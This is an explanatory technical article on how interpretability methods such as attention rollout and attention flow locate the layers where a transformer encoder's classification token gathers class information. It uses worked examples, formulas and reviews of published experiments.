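# Where classification information forms across the layers of fine-tuned transformer encoders

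## The classification token and three meanings of "where information forms"

A transformer encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole sequence at once, such as a sentence cut into word pieces or an image cut into patches, and returns one vector for each element. Engineers use encoders mostly for questions with short answers, such as whether a review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, or what a photograph shows. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set the pattern for text in *BERT*. Their model puts one extra element, the classification token, in front of every input, and a small trained layer computes the answer from that token's last vector alone. Six years later, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) observed in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* that many search and classification pipelines still ran on the original BERT.

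The model has 12 or more layers between the input and that last vector, and each layer rewrites every vector. The classification token's vector starts out identical for every input and ends up different for a positive and a negative review. Researchers have several ways of finding the layer where this happens, and their results do not always agree. The disagreement comes partly from the methods and partly from the question of where information forms, which has at least three meanings.

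### One sentence through twelve layers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, and BERT keeps the encoder half almost unchanged. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters.

Suppose a BERT-base model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative receives the sentence "The film was not good". A tokeniser splits the text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, keeping common words whole. BERT puts the classification token, written [CLS], at the front and a separator token at the end, so the model works on seven tokens. The input vector of each token is the sum of three learned embeddings: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. For the classification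 token, all three are the same in every input, so its input vector contains no information about the film.

Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$, meaning its vector after layer $l$. Token 0 is the classification token, and $l=0$ stands for the input embeddings. Each layer has two blocks, and the first is self-attention. In every head, three learned matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value:

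$$q_i = h_iW^Q,\qquad k_j = h_jW^K,\qquad v_j = h_jW^V .$$

The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, turns the results into shares, and averages the values by those shares:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in BERT-base. Dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing so large that training stalls. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ of one head form a square matrix, here seven by seven, in which each row sums to 1. If the classification token's row has weights of 0.5 for the token itself, 0.3 for "good" and 0.2 for "not", the head returns the sum of 0.5 times the token's own value, 0.3 times the value of "good" and 0.2 times the value of "not". Twelve heads do this in parallel, each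 with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix.

That result does not replace the old state. A residual connection adds the old state back in, and layer normalisation then rescales the sum. The second block, a feed-forward network, consists of two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, and it has a residual connection and a normalisation of its own:

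$$u_i=\mathrm{LN}\big(h_i^{(l-1)}+\mathrm{Attn}_i\big),\qquad h_i^{(l)}=\mathrm{LN}\big(u_i+\mathrm{FFN}(u_i)\big).$$

The feed-forward network, normalisation and residual connection all work on each position separately. Content from other tokens can therefore enter the classification token only through attention, which is why so much of the research on depth starts from attention weights. However, these weights do not account for the residual connection. Even when a head puts all its weight on "good", its output is only added to the classification token's existing state.

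In layer 1, the classification token draws on the input embeddings, so the vector at the position of "good" represents only that word and its place in the sentence. From layer 2 onward, that vector may also contain information from "not", which can then reach the classification token indirectly. A path from one input token to the classification token after layer 12 can pass through any of seven positions after each of the first 11 layers, which gives $7^{11}$ possible paths, or almost two billion.

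In the version that Devlin and colleagues describe, the classification head at the top of the model is a single matrix $W$ with one row per class. Multiplying each row by $h_0^{(12)}$ gives the class scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling (2025) point out in *MaxPoolBERT* that the head in the original code also includes a tanh function, which they omit in their own experiments.

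### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the gradient

BERT is pretrained on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned. Pretraining uses two tasks. In the main one, the model predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from their context. Of these, 80% are replaced by a mask symbol, 10% are replaced by a random token, and 10% stay unchanged. This task trains the final states of ordinary tokens but gives the classification token no target. That token's only pretraining target comes from next-sentence prediction, in which the model uses the token's final state to decide whether the second of two passages really followed the first. It did in half the cases. The pretrained model gets 97% to 98% of these right, yet Devlin and colleagues warn that this final state is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning".

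Their own ablation suggests that this preparation matters little for tasks like sentiment classification. They pretrained a second model without next-sentence prediction and fine-tuned both. Accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, fell from 92.7% to 92.6%. It fell further, from 88.4% to 84.9%, on QNLI, where the model must judge whether a passage answers a question. So fine-tuning can build a working classification token almost from scratch, at least when the task does not require comparing two texts. ModernBERT, an encoder by Warner and colleagues, omits next-sentence prediction.

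Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, adds the matrix $W$, and trains on labelled examples. For two classes, $W$ has 1,536 entries. These are the only new parameters, but training adjusts all 110 million. Before fine-tuning, the model has no trained class scores, and DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, give that as a reason why gradients from a class score mean little in a model that has only been pretrained.

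The loss depends on the final state of the classification token and on $W$, and on no other final state. For any other token $j$ this gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j^{(12)}}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j^{(11)}}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_0^{(12)}}\;\frac{\partial h_0^{(12)}}{\partial h_j^{(11)}} .$$

The state of "good" after layer 12 gets no training signal, because the classification head doesn't use it. The state after layer 11 affects the loss only through its key and value when the classification token attends to it in layer 12. Both effects include the attention weight $\alpha_{0j}$ as a factor, so an attention head that gives "good" almost no weight also passes back almost no gradient. In earlier layers, "good" can also affect the loss through "not" or the separator, but every route ends at the classification token.

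The loss therefore has no term that rewards representing the class in an ordinary token's state. Training will still produce such a state wherever it helps the classification token in later layers. The design does not determine whether the model computes the class at the other tokens and then passes it to the classification token, or computes it at the classification token by combining information from the others.

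### Image encoders, and encoders that average

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, maps each patch linearly to a vector, and puts a learned class token, modelled on BERT's, in front. A 512 by 512 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 1,024 patch tokens. The base model takes its dimensions from BERT-base, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, and 768 numbers in each token's vector.

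The vision transformer and BERT differ in two ways relevant to depth. First, the vision transformer normalises before each block, not after, so the final state of the class token is the sum of its input embedding and whatever each block added, normalised once at the end. In BERT, every layer rescales the running total twice, which makes it harder to say how much of an early contribution survives. Second, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained the vision transformer on labelled images with a classification head on the class token, so that token has already learnt to collect class information when fine-tuning begins. BERT's token was pretrained only for next-sentence prediction. A result about depth in one kind of encoder may therefore not hold for the other, even though their diagrams look the same.

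Some encoders have no classification token and instead average the final states of all tokens. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) reports that, among image models, CeiT and T2T-ViT use a class token, while Swin Transformer and CPVT average the patches, which improved CPVT's accuracy. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a textbook account, says that the class token performs better and has the advantage that the network refines one global representation from layer to layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging does about as well with a suitable learning rate, so accuracy seems to give little reason to prefer either. The choice matters a good deal for studying depth, because under averaging the gradient reaches every final state directly and no single token has to hold the class information.

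Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* documentation lists two pooling options for classifiers, "cls" and "mean", with "cls" as the library default. But a configuration file for ModernBERT-base hosted on Hugging Face sets the option to "mean", as does the file for a Hugging Face sentiment classifier built on the same model. Anyone tracing the classification token in a ModernBERT classifier should check its configuration file first, since the head may use mean pooling instead.

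Attention in ModernBERT is also partly local. In the base model, every third of the 22 layers is global, meaning each token can attend to all others. In the remaining layers, a token attends only to a window of 128 tokens around it. Information from a word near the end of a long review can therefore reach the classification token directly only in the global layers, and otherwise has to pass through intermediate tokens. The architecture thus partly determines the layers at which distant content can reach the classification token.

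### Routing depth, readable depth and causal depth

Back to "The film was not good", and to two imaginary 12-layer classifiers that both answer "negative".

In the relay model, the classification token gets the topic from "film" in layer 2. In layer 3, the token "good" receives information from "not", and from then on its state represents a negative verdict. The verdict reaches the classification token only in layer 9, when one head gives "good" a high weight and copies the verdict over. In the collecting model, the classification token receives information from "not" and "good" separately in layer 1 and gets no important information from other tokens afterwards. Its feed-forward blocks don't finish combining the two words into a negative verdict until layer 7.

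Routing depth means the layers at which content from other tokens enters the classification token. Readable depth means the first layer at which the class can be predicted well from that token's state. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen hidden states. Causal depth means the layers at which disturbing the flow of information into the token changes the model's decision.

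| | Relay model | Collecting model |
|---|---|---|
| Routing depth | layers 2 and 9 | layer 1 |
| Readable depth | layer 9 | layer 7 |
| Causal depth | layer 9 | layer 1 |
| Verdict first present | in "good", after layer 3 | in the classification token, after layer 7 |

In the relay model, the class is present after layer 3 but is held outside the classification token until layer 9, so a study that looked only at that token would conclude that the class forms in layer 9. The topic of the sentence enters at layer 2 but doesn't affect the predicted class, so layer 2 is a routing depth but not a causal one. In the collecting model, the class becomes readable six layers after the last content that affects the prediction enters.

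Disturbing one layer at a time can fail to reveal causal depth. Suppose that in the relay model the separator also holds the verdict, and that the classification token reads from the separator in layer 10. Cutting attention in layer 9 alone then does not change the decision, because the verdict still arrives in layer 10. Cutting it in layer 10 alone does not change the decision either, because the verdict has already arrived in layer 9. Testing each layer separately would therefore show no dependence on either, although the decision depends on the two together.

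Some evidence suggests that ordinary tokens in real models do contain the answer. Citing Rogers and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues, Behrendt and colleagues report that all final states in BERT contain information about the whole sentence, and that classifying from a different position reduces accuracy only slightly. These findings concern the last layer, after 12 rounds of mixing between tokens, so they do not show that ordinary tokens contained the class before the classification token did.

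Behrendt and colleagues then tried to give the classification token more information by letting it attend once more to all the final states before the head. This raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 79.63 to 80.70. Pooling each token's last three layers before this step raised the average to 80.88. The gains came mostly from small datasets, especially one with 634 training examples. On MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, the version with pooling scored 83.82, below plain BERT's 84.27. With enough labeled examples, the ordinary 12 layers already seem to give the head the information it can use.

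### Attribution, faithfulness and rank correlation

An attribution is a score for how much an input token, a head or a layer contributed to a state or an output. Some attributions come from attention weights, as in attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Others come from gradients, or from deleting a word and measuring how much the class score changes. They often disagree, and plausibility is a poor basis for choosing between them, because a reader will find an attribution that highlights "not" and "good" convincing whether or not the model used those words. The relevant standard is faithfulness, meaning how far the attribution reflects what the model computes. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they commonly compare an attribution with the effect of an intervention, such as deletion.

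For that comparison many papers use Spearman's rank correlation, which looks at the order of the scores and ignores their size. Rank the $n$ tokens by each method, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of token $i$, and, if there are no ties, compute

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated orders. For example, if an attention method ranks five words "not", "good", "film", "was", "the", and deletion ranks them "good", "not", "film", "the", "was", then four words differ by one place each. The squared differences sum to 4, so $\rho = 1-24/120 = 0.8$.

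Half of the shortfall in this example comes from "was" and "the", which hardly matter to the verdict. In a long input, most ranks belong to such tokens, and their order can largely determine the coefficient. Short inputs can score high by chance. With five words, a random order reaches 0.8 or more one time in 15, so a high value for a single sentence is weak evidence, and only an average over many inputs is very informative.

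## Attention rollout and attention flow

In the upper layers of an encoder, each position combines information from many tokens, so an attention weight there refers to a position rather than a single word. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace these weights back to the input tokens. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Attention flow treats the matrices as a flow network, with attention weights as capacities, and computes the maximum flow from the classification token to each input token.

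Both methods need only the attention weights from one run of the model. Rollout is still in use, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer with the formula unchanged. Both methods also give a result for every layer, but much of the pattern across layers follows from the formulas and would appear in almost any model, so these results are not a direct measure of routing depth.

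### From attention matrices to rollout

Rollout starts by averaging the attention matrices $\alpha^{(l,h)}$ of a layer's $H$ heads:

$$W_{\mathrm{att}}^{(l)}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(l,h)} .$$

Each row of the average still sums to 1. The next step adds the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write the new states as the old states plus what attention brings in, $V_{l+1}=V_l+W_{\mathrm{att}}V_l=(W_{\mathrm{att}}+I)V_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rows of $W_{\mathrm{att}}+I$ sum to 2, so they divide by 2:

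$$A^{(l)}=0.5\,W_{\mathrm{att}}^{(l)}+0.5\,I .$$

This step contains most of the method's assumptions. It leaves out the value matrices, the output matrix, the feed-forward network and layer normalisation. It also gives a token's old state and the output of attention equal weight in every layer and for every input.

Rollout then multiplies the layers together, with the lowest layer on the right:

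$$R^{(l)}=A^{(l)}R^{(l-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I,\qquad R^{(L)}=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)} .$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the sum, over all paths from input token $j$ to token $i$ at the top layer, of the product of the weights along each path. Matrix multiplication computes this sum without listing the paths. The row of interest is the classification token's, which sums to 1, so its entries can be read as the input tokens' shares in that token's final state.

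Suppose a model has two layers and its input has three tokens: the classification token, "good" and "film". The columns of each row are in that order.

| Row | Attention weights | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, "good" | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) |
| Layer 1, "film" | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.05, 0.25, 0.7) |
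| Layer 2, classification token | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |

The last row gives the weights for combining the three rows above it:

$$0.6\,(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)+0.1\,(0.05,\,0.9,\,0.05)+0.3\,(0.05,\,0.25,\,0.7)=(0.38,\;0.345,\;0.275).$$

Rollout gives "good" a higher score than "film" (0.345 against 0.275), even though the classification token gives "film" three times the weight of "good" in layer 2. Someone looking only at this last layer's attention would conclude that the model relied on "film". More than half of the score for "good" (0.18) entered the classification token in layer 1 and stayed there. Another 0.09 came through the position of "good", and 0.075 came through the position of "film", whose vector was already one quarter "good" after layer 1.

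Averaging the heads can hide the event that a study of depth is meant to detect. Suppose that in the relay model of the previous section, the one head that copies the verdict in layer 9 gives "good" a weight of 0.96 and the other 11 heads give it nothing. The average is then 0.08, and the residual step reduces it to 0.04. To examine one head at a time, Abnar and Zuidema describe using that head's own matrix in the layer of interest and pooling the heads in all layers below. The lower heads have to be pooled because each layer mixes its heads' outputs before the next layer begins.

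### Rollout from the input and rollout to the top

The product can stop short at either end. Multiplying layers 1 to $l$ gives $R^{(l)}$, whose first row describes how the input tokens make up the classification token's state after layer $l$. Multiplying layers $s$ to $L$ gives

$$R^{(L:s)}=A^{(L)}\cdots A^{(s)},$$

whose first row describes how the hidden states after layer $s-1$ make up the final state. The columns now stand for vectors partway up the model, which may hold content from several words.

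These two products can rank the same positions differently. In the example, rollout from the input ranks "good" above "film". Rollout from layer 2 to the top is the last row of the table, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and ranks the position of "film" above that of "good". Both rankings are correct by the method's definition, because by layer 2 the vector at "film" contains part of "good".

The rollout matrix $R^{(l)}$ helps to trace which words have reached the classification token by a given layer, and $R^{(L:s)}$ helps to locate the positions that still hold content the token will use later. In the relay model, rollout from layer 9 to the top would point to the position of "good", which holds the verdict at that stage. Rollout from the input would spread that contribution over "good" and "not". Layer-selective rollout, which researchers have tried on image classifiers, also multiplies only selected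 layers.

### Attention flow as a maximum-flow problem

Attention flow uses the same matrices $A^{(l)}$ but treats each entry as the capacity of an edge in a flow network, a directed graph in which each edge has an upper limit on what it can carry. The nodes are the tokens at every layer, and the edges run from each token to all tokens one layer down. The source is the classification token at the layer of interest, and the sink is one input token. At every node between them, the flow out must equal the flow in. A standard algorithm finds the largest total flow from source to sink, which Abnar and Zuidema use as the input token's score.

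A path can carry no more than its narrowest edge allows, so attention flow uses the minimum weight along the path instead of the product. With only two layers, no two paths share an edge, so the score is the sum of these minima. For "good" in the example, the path through the classification token carries $\min(0.6, 0.3)=0.3$, the path through "good" carries 0.1, and the path through "film" carries 0.25, for a total of 0.65. "Film" gets 0.45 and the classification token 0.70. These scores come from three separate problems and add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. With more layers, paths can share edges, and the algorithm must avoid using the same capacity twice.

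Attention flow requires far more computation than attention rollout. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give $O(d\,n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for flow. The rollout figure applies when one needs only the classification token's row, which can be multiplied by one matrix per layer, starting from the top. Computing the whole product takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per layer. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, the two expressions come to about 3 million for rollout and 10 trillion for flow. *AtMan* (2023) rules out attention flow for large language models on these grounds and notes that earlier researchers had difficulty using it on BERT.

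Newer algorithms narrow the gap in theory. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) list a 2023 method whose running time grows almost linearly with the number of edges, here about $d\,n^2$. They still consider running time the main limitation of their own flow-based method. On one short sentence, their implementation took 2.3 seconds for flow and 0.15 seconds for rollout.

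*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gives a theoretical argument for flow. A player's Shapley value is its share of a joint payoff, calculated as its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Shapley values are the only division of the payoff that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that if the players are tokens of one layer and the payoff is the total flow, each token's outflow is its Shapley value. They also argue that rollout scores cannot be Shapley values for any payoff.

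Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that this outflow is not well defined. The proof solves the flow problem once for all tokens together. The largest total flow is unique, but its division among the tokens usually is not. In the two-layer example, with the classification token as the source and all three input tokens as sinks, the largest total is 1, and "good" can receive anything from 0 to 0.65 without changing it. To single out one solution, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that grows as the flow through an edge nears its limits. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends flow to models with a decoder, instead computes a separate maximum flow for each token and defines the payoff as their sum. That gives unique scores, but with such a payoff the Shapley property is true almost by definition.

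The payoff matters more for questions about depth than the uniqueness does. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has some flow in layer $k-1$ and none in layer $k$, the model must have extracted everything the token holds about the label before layer $k$. This almost never happens, because a softmax gives every token it covers a weight above zero. Even if it did, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the payoff is an amount of flow through attention weights, calculated without the label or the class score.

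### What a fixed mixing ratio says about depth

The fixed 0.5 determines how much each layer can contribute to the rollout. To see this, let attention supply a share $r$ of each new state, so that $A^{(l)}=(1-r)I+rW_{\mathrm{att}}^{(l)}$. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, uses this general form, in which ordinary rollout is the case $r=0.5$. Expanding the product from the top down gives

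$$R^{(L)}=(1-r)^L I+\sum_{l=1}^{L} r(1-r)^{L-l}\;W_{\mathrm{att}}^{(l)}R^{(l-1)} .$$

The rows of each $W_{\mathrm{att}}^{(l)}R^{(l-1)}$ sum to 1, so its coefficient, $r(1-r)^{L-l}$, is the share of the final state that last came in through attention at layer $l$ and then passed only through residual connections. This coefficient depends only on $r$ and the number of layers after $l$, not on anything the model learned.

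For 12 layers, the shares are as follows.

| Last came in through attention at | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 10 to 12 | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Layers 7 to 9 | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Layers 1 to 6 | 1.5% | 19.3% |
| Never | 0.02% | 6.9% |

Under ordinary rollout, layer 12 alone supplies half of the final state, and the lower half of the model supplies 1.5%. These shares are the same for a fine-tuned BERT and for one with random weights. At $r=0.2$, the last three layers supply less than half. So a claim that most content reaches the classification token in the last few layers may only reflect the choice of $r$.

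Strictly, $r$ equals the mixing ratio only when the classification token gives itself no attention weight. If it gives itself a weight of 0.2 in every layer, only $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ of each new state comes from other tokens, and the last three layers supply 78.4% of the final state by that count. Under rollout, learning can affect the depth profile only through the weight the token gives itself, which cannot raise the mixing ratio above 0.5.

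The real ratio appears to be much lower than 0.5. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) reports an average of about 16% to 19%. Even so, *GlobEnc* (2022) finds that a fixed 0.5 works better than ignoring the residual connection.

The two imaginary classifiers from the previous section illustrate the problem with rollout. In the relay model, the content that decides the class enters in layer 9 with a rollout weight of 0.04. Layers 10, 11 and 12 each halve that weight along the residual path, leaving 0.005 at the top. Rollout therefore attributes half a percent of the final state to this content and up to half to whatever arrives in layer 12.

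In the collecting model, everything that matters reaches the classification token in layer 1. Rollout would show this correctly if the token attended only to itself in later layers, because its row would stop changing. But a token with nothing left to collect can also attend to the separator. Rola cites a finding by Clark and colleagues that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes there. If the classification token attended only to the separator in layers 2 to 12, the residual path in rollout would preserve only $0.5^{11}$, or 0.05%, of the token's state after layer 1. Rollout would then attribute the decision mainly to the separator's content, even though the decision does not use it.

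### Why the rows become alike

In a deep model, rollout also tends to make the rows of $R^{(L)}$ almost identical, so the classification token's row hardly differs from any other token's. This happens because each row of $R^{(l)}=A^{(l)}R^{(l-1)}$ is a weighted average of the rows of $R^{(l-1)}$, and this repeated averaging shrinks the differences between rows layer by layer.

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far this has gone. For a matrix $P$ whose rows each sum to 1, it is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

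$$\kappa(P)=\frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j\left|P_{ij}-P_{kj}\right| .$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ is 0 when all rows of a matrix are the same and 1 when some pair of rows has no overlap. It is useful for rollout because the coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients, and adding the residual connection gives $\kappa(A^{(l)})\le\frac{1}{2}\big(1+\kappa(W_{\mathrm{att}}^{(l)})\big)$.

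In layer 1 of the worked example, the two most different attention rows are those of "good" and "film", and $\kappa(W_{\mathrm{att}}^{(1)})=0.3$. Adding the residual connection raises the coefficient to 0.65. If a 12-layer model used this same matrix in every layer, the coefficient of its rollout would be at most $0.65^{12}$, about 0.006. All three tokens would then have nearly the same row, roughly (0.11, 0.73, 0.16), so "good" would dominate the row of "film" as much as that of the classification token.

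The bound for a single layer is often exact. Rola proves that this happens when, in at least one of the pairs of tokens whose rows differ most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. "Good" and "film" meet this condition in the example. Rola also checked 512 texts in DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, and found that the condition held in every layer for every text when the classification and separator tokens were left out. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, it held in only 64% of cases and failed in the later layers.

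Even where the bound for each layer is exact, the rows of the product converge faster than the bounds imply. In three sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, Rola found that the combined bound was five to thirty times larger than the measured coefficient of the rollout averaged over images. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) compares trained attention matrices with random ones. The rows of a product of random matrices of this kind converge at an exponential rate, a result known since 1977. They converge faster in a trained transformer because as the token vectors become more alike, so do the attention rows computed from them.

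Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured the effect at different depths. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict a person's age from blood measurements, with one token per measurement. The models average their final states and have no classification token, but the rollout calculation is the same. The coefficient of the rollout, averaged over the test set, was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The models explained between 68.6% and 69.8% of the variance in age at every depth. Because the rollout pattern changed by a factor of about 100,000 while performance hardly changed, the predictions are unlikely to depend on it.

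The rate of decline suggests that the rollout formula causes it. If all rows of every attention matrix were identical, the rows of the rollout would differ only by the residual term $0.5^L I$, and the coefficient would be exactly $0.5^L$, which is 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20. The measured values are within a factor of two of this at every depth. Most of the remaining difference between tokens' rows in these models therefore came from the fixed weight of 0.5 that rollout gives each token's own representation from the previous layer.

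The values in the common row do depend on training. Biccari and colleagues measured the row's distance from a perfectly even row, as the sum of absolute differences, and found 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and about 0.02 in models with random weights. They conclude that identical rows alone are not evidence of learning. Their rollout ranking of all 72 measurements was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a gradient method, although the two methods shared at least half of their top six on average.

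Identical rows in the rollout also do not mean that the tokens have become identical in the model. For the 24-layer DINOv2, the averaged rollout has a coefficient of 0.0022. If rollout described the model accurately, every image patch would have nearly the same representation. As Rola points out, engineers use that model's patch states to label individual pixels and estimate their depth, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable. Rollout must therefore leave out the parts of the network that keep the patches distinct.

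For a classifier, this means that in a deep encoder the classification token's row mostly shows which tokens receive a lot of attention from all tokens, directly or indirectly. The row also cannot distinguish between classes, because the rollout formula does not include the matrix that computes the class scores. A sentiment head and a topic head on the same frozen encoder would therefore get identical rollouts. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* and *AtMan* both note this limitation.

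### Abnar and Zuidema's experiments

Abnar and Zuidema's original tests used a small encoder with 6 layers, 8 heads and vectors of 128 numbers, trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model should answer singular, so it has to rely on "key" rather than the nearer "cabinets". The task suits a test of attribution because it is clear which word should matter. As in BERT, a classification token feeds the classifier, and the model was right 96% of the time.

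As a standard of comparison, they used blank-out, which replaces one token at a time with an "unknown" symbol and measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between these changes and the classification token's attention scores at each layer, and averaged it over 2,000 sentences. They also compared the attention scores with input gradients.

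| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
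| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Raw attention is a good guide to the input only in layer 1, where each position still represents its own word. It is useless for this in the middle layers, which supports tracing attention weights back to the input. Rollout's scores rise steadily up to layer 6, while flow's level off at layer 3. These curves do not necessarily show that the classification token has gathered the information needed for classification by layer 3 or layer 5.

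The drop in layer 1 is a reason to be careful. Raw attention scores 0.69 against blank-out there, and rollout scores 0.32, although the two differ only by the residual connection. In the classification token's row, including that connection halves every entry and adds 0.5 to the token's own. This moves the classification token to first place and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged, so its change of rank seems to account for the whole drop. An effect of this size is plausible for short inputs. If two rankings of ten tokens match perfectly, moving one token from last place to first in one of them lowers Spearman's $\rho$ from 1 to 0.45.

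The classification token loses that lead as more layers enter the product, whatever the model does. With ten tokens and perfectly even attention, rollout after one layer gives the classification token a weight of 0.55 on its own state and 0.05 on each other token. After six layers the weights are 0.114 and 0.098, close enough for small differences in attention to reorder them. At least part of rollout's climb from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore come from this shrinking lead rather than from content that arrives in layers 2 to 6.

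Flow would level off early for a similar reason. With the same even attention, the maximum flow from the classification token to any one other token is 0.05 after one layer, 0.5 after two, 0.95 after three and 1 from the fourth layer on. It cannot exceed 1 because the classification token can send out no more than that. An input token also can receive no more than the sum of its column in $A^{(1)}$. Once flow reaches these limits, further layers cannot change the scores, and the ranking depends on attention in layer 1.

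Abnar and Zuidema describe real attention as nearly uniform above layer 3 in the examples they plot. They also observe that flow gives similar scores to a group of strongly attended tokens, as one would expect if several tokens had reached the upper limit. The plateau at layer 3 may well result from the calculation, so it is poor evidence that the model had finished collecting information by then.

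The correlations also varied widely across sentences. At layer 6, the correlations with blank-out scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow, so with an average of 0.7, many sentences had a much weaker match. In one example that the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a noun that was not the subject, which fits the error.

Abnar and Zuidema also tried the methods on pretrained models. They gave BERT two sentences with a hidden pronoun and checked whether the attention scores were higher for the person whose pronoun the model predicted. In "The author talked to Sara about [hidden] book", both rollout and flow matched the prediction. In "Mary convinced John of [hidden] love", only flow matched it. These two examples illustrate the methods but are too few to test them.

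Abnar and Zuidema report only one numerical result for a fine-tuned pretrained classifier, and it is much weaker. They compared the scores with input gradients for 100 sentences, using DistilBERT fine-tuned for SST-2, the film-review task. At the last layer, the correlation was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With 100 sentences, the standard error of each average is about 0.02, so the advantage over raw attention is small and uncertain. Abnar and Zuidema call all three correlations very low and warn that rollout and flow depend on many simplifying assumptions. The low correlations could also mean that the gradients measure importance poorly. A blank-out test would help to decide, but they report none for this model.

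Azarkhalili and Libbrecht later ran a larger test on BERT models fine-tuned for five classification tasks. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means the method found tokens the prediction depended on.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 |
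| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, the reverse of what Abnar and Zuidema had found in their small model. Flow did better than raw attention on four. This test's version of flow differs from the original in that its definition has no residual term and it solves one problem for all tokens together. Masking most of a text produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data, which adds noise to every score. The test ranks words rather than layers, so even a high score would not confirm that a word's content entered the classification token at the depth rollout assigns to it.

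## Adding value vectors, residuals and normalisation to attention

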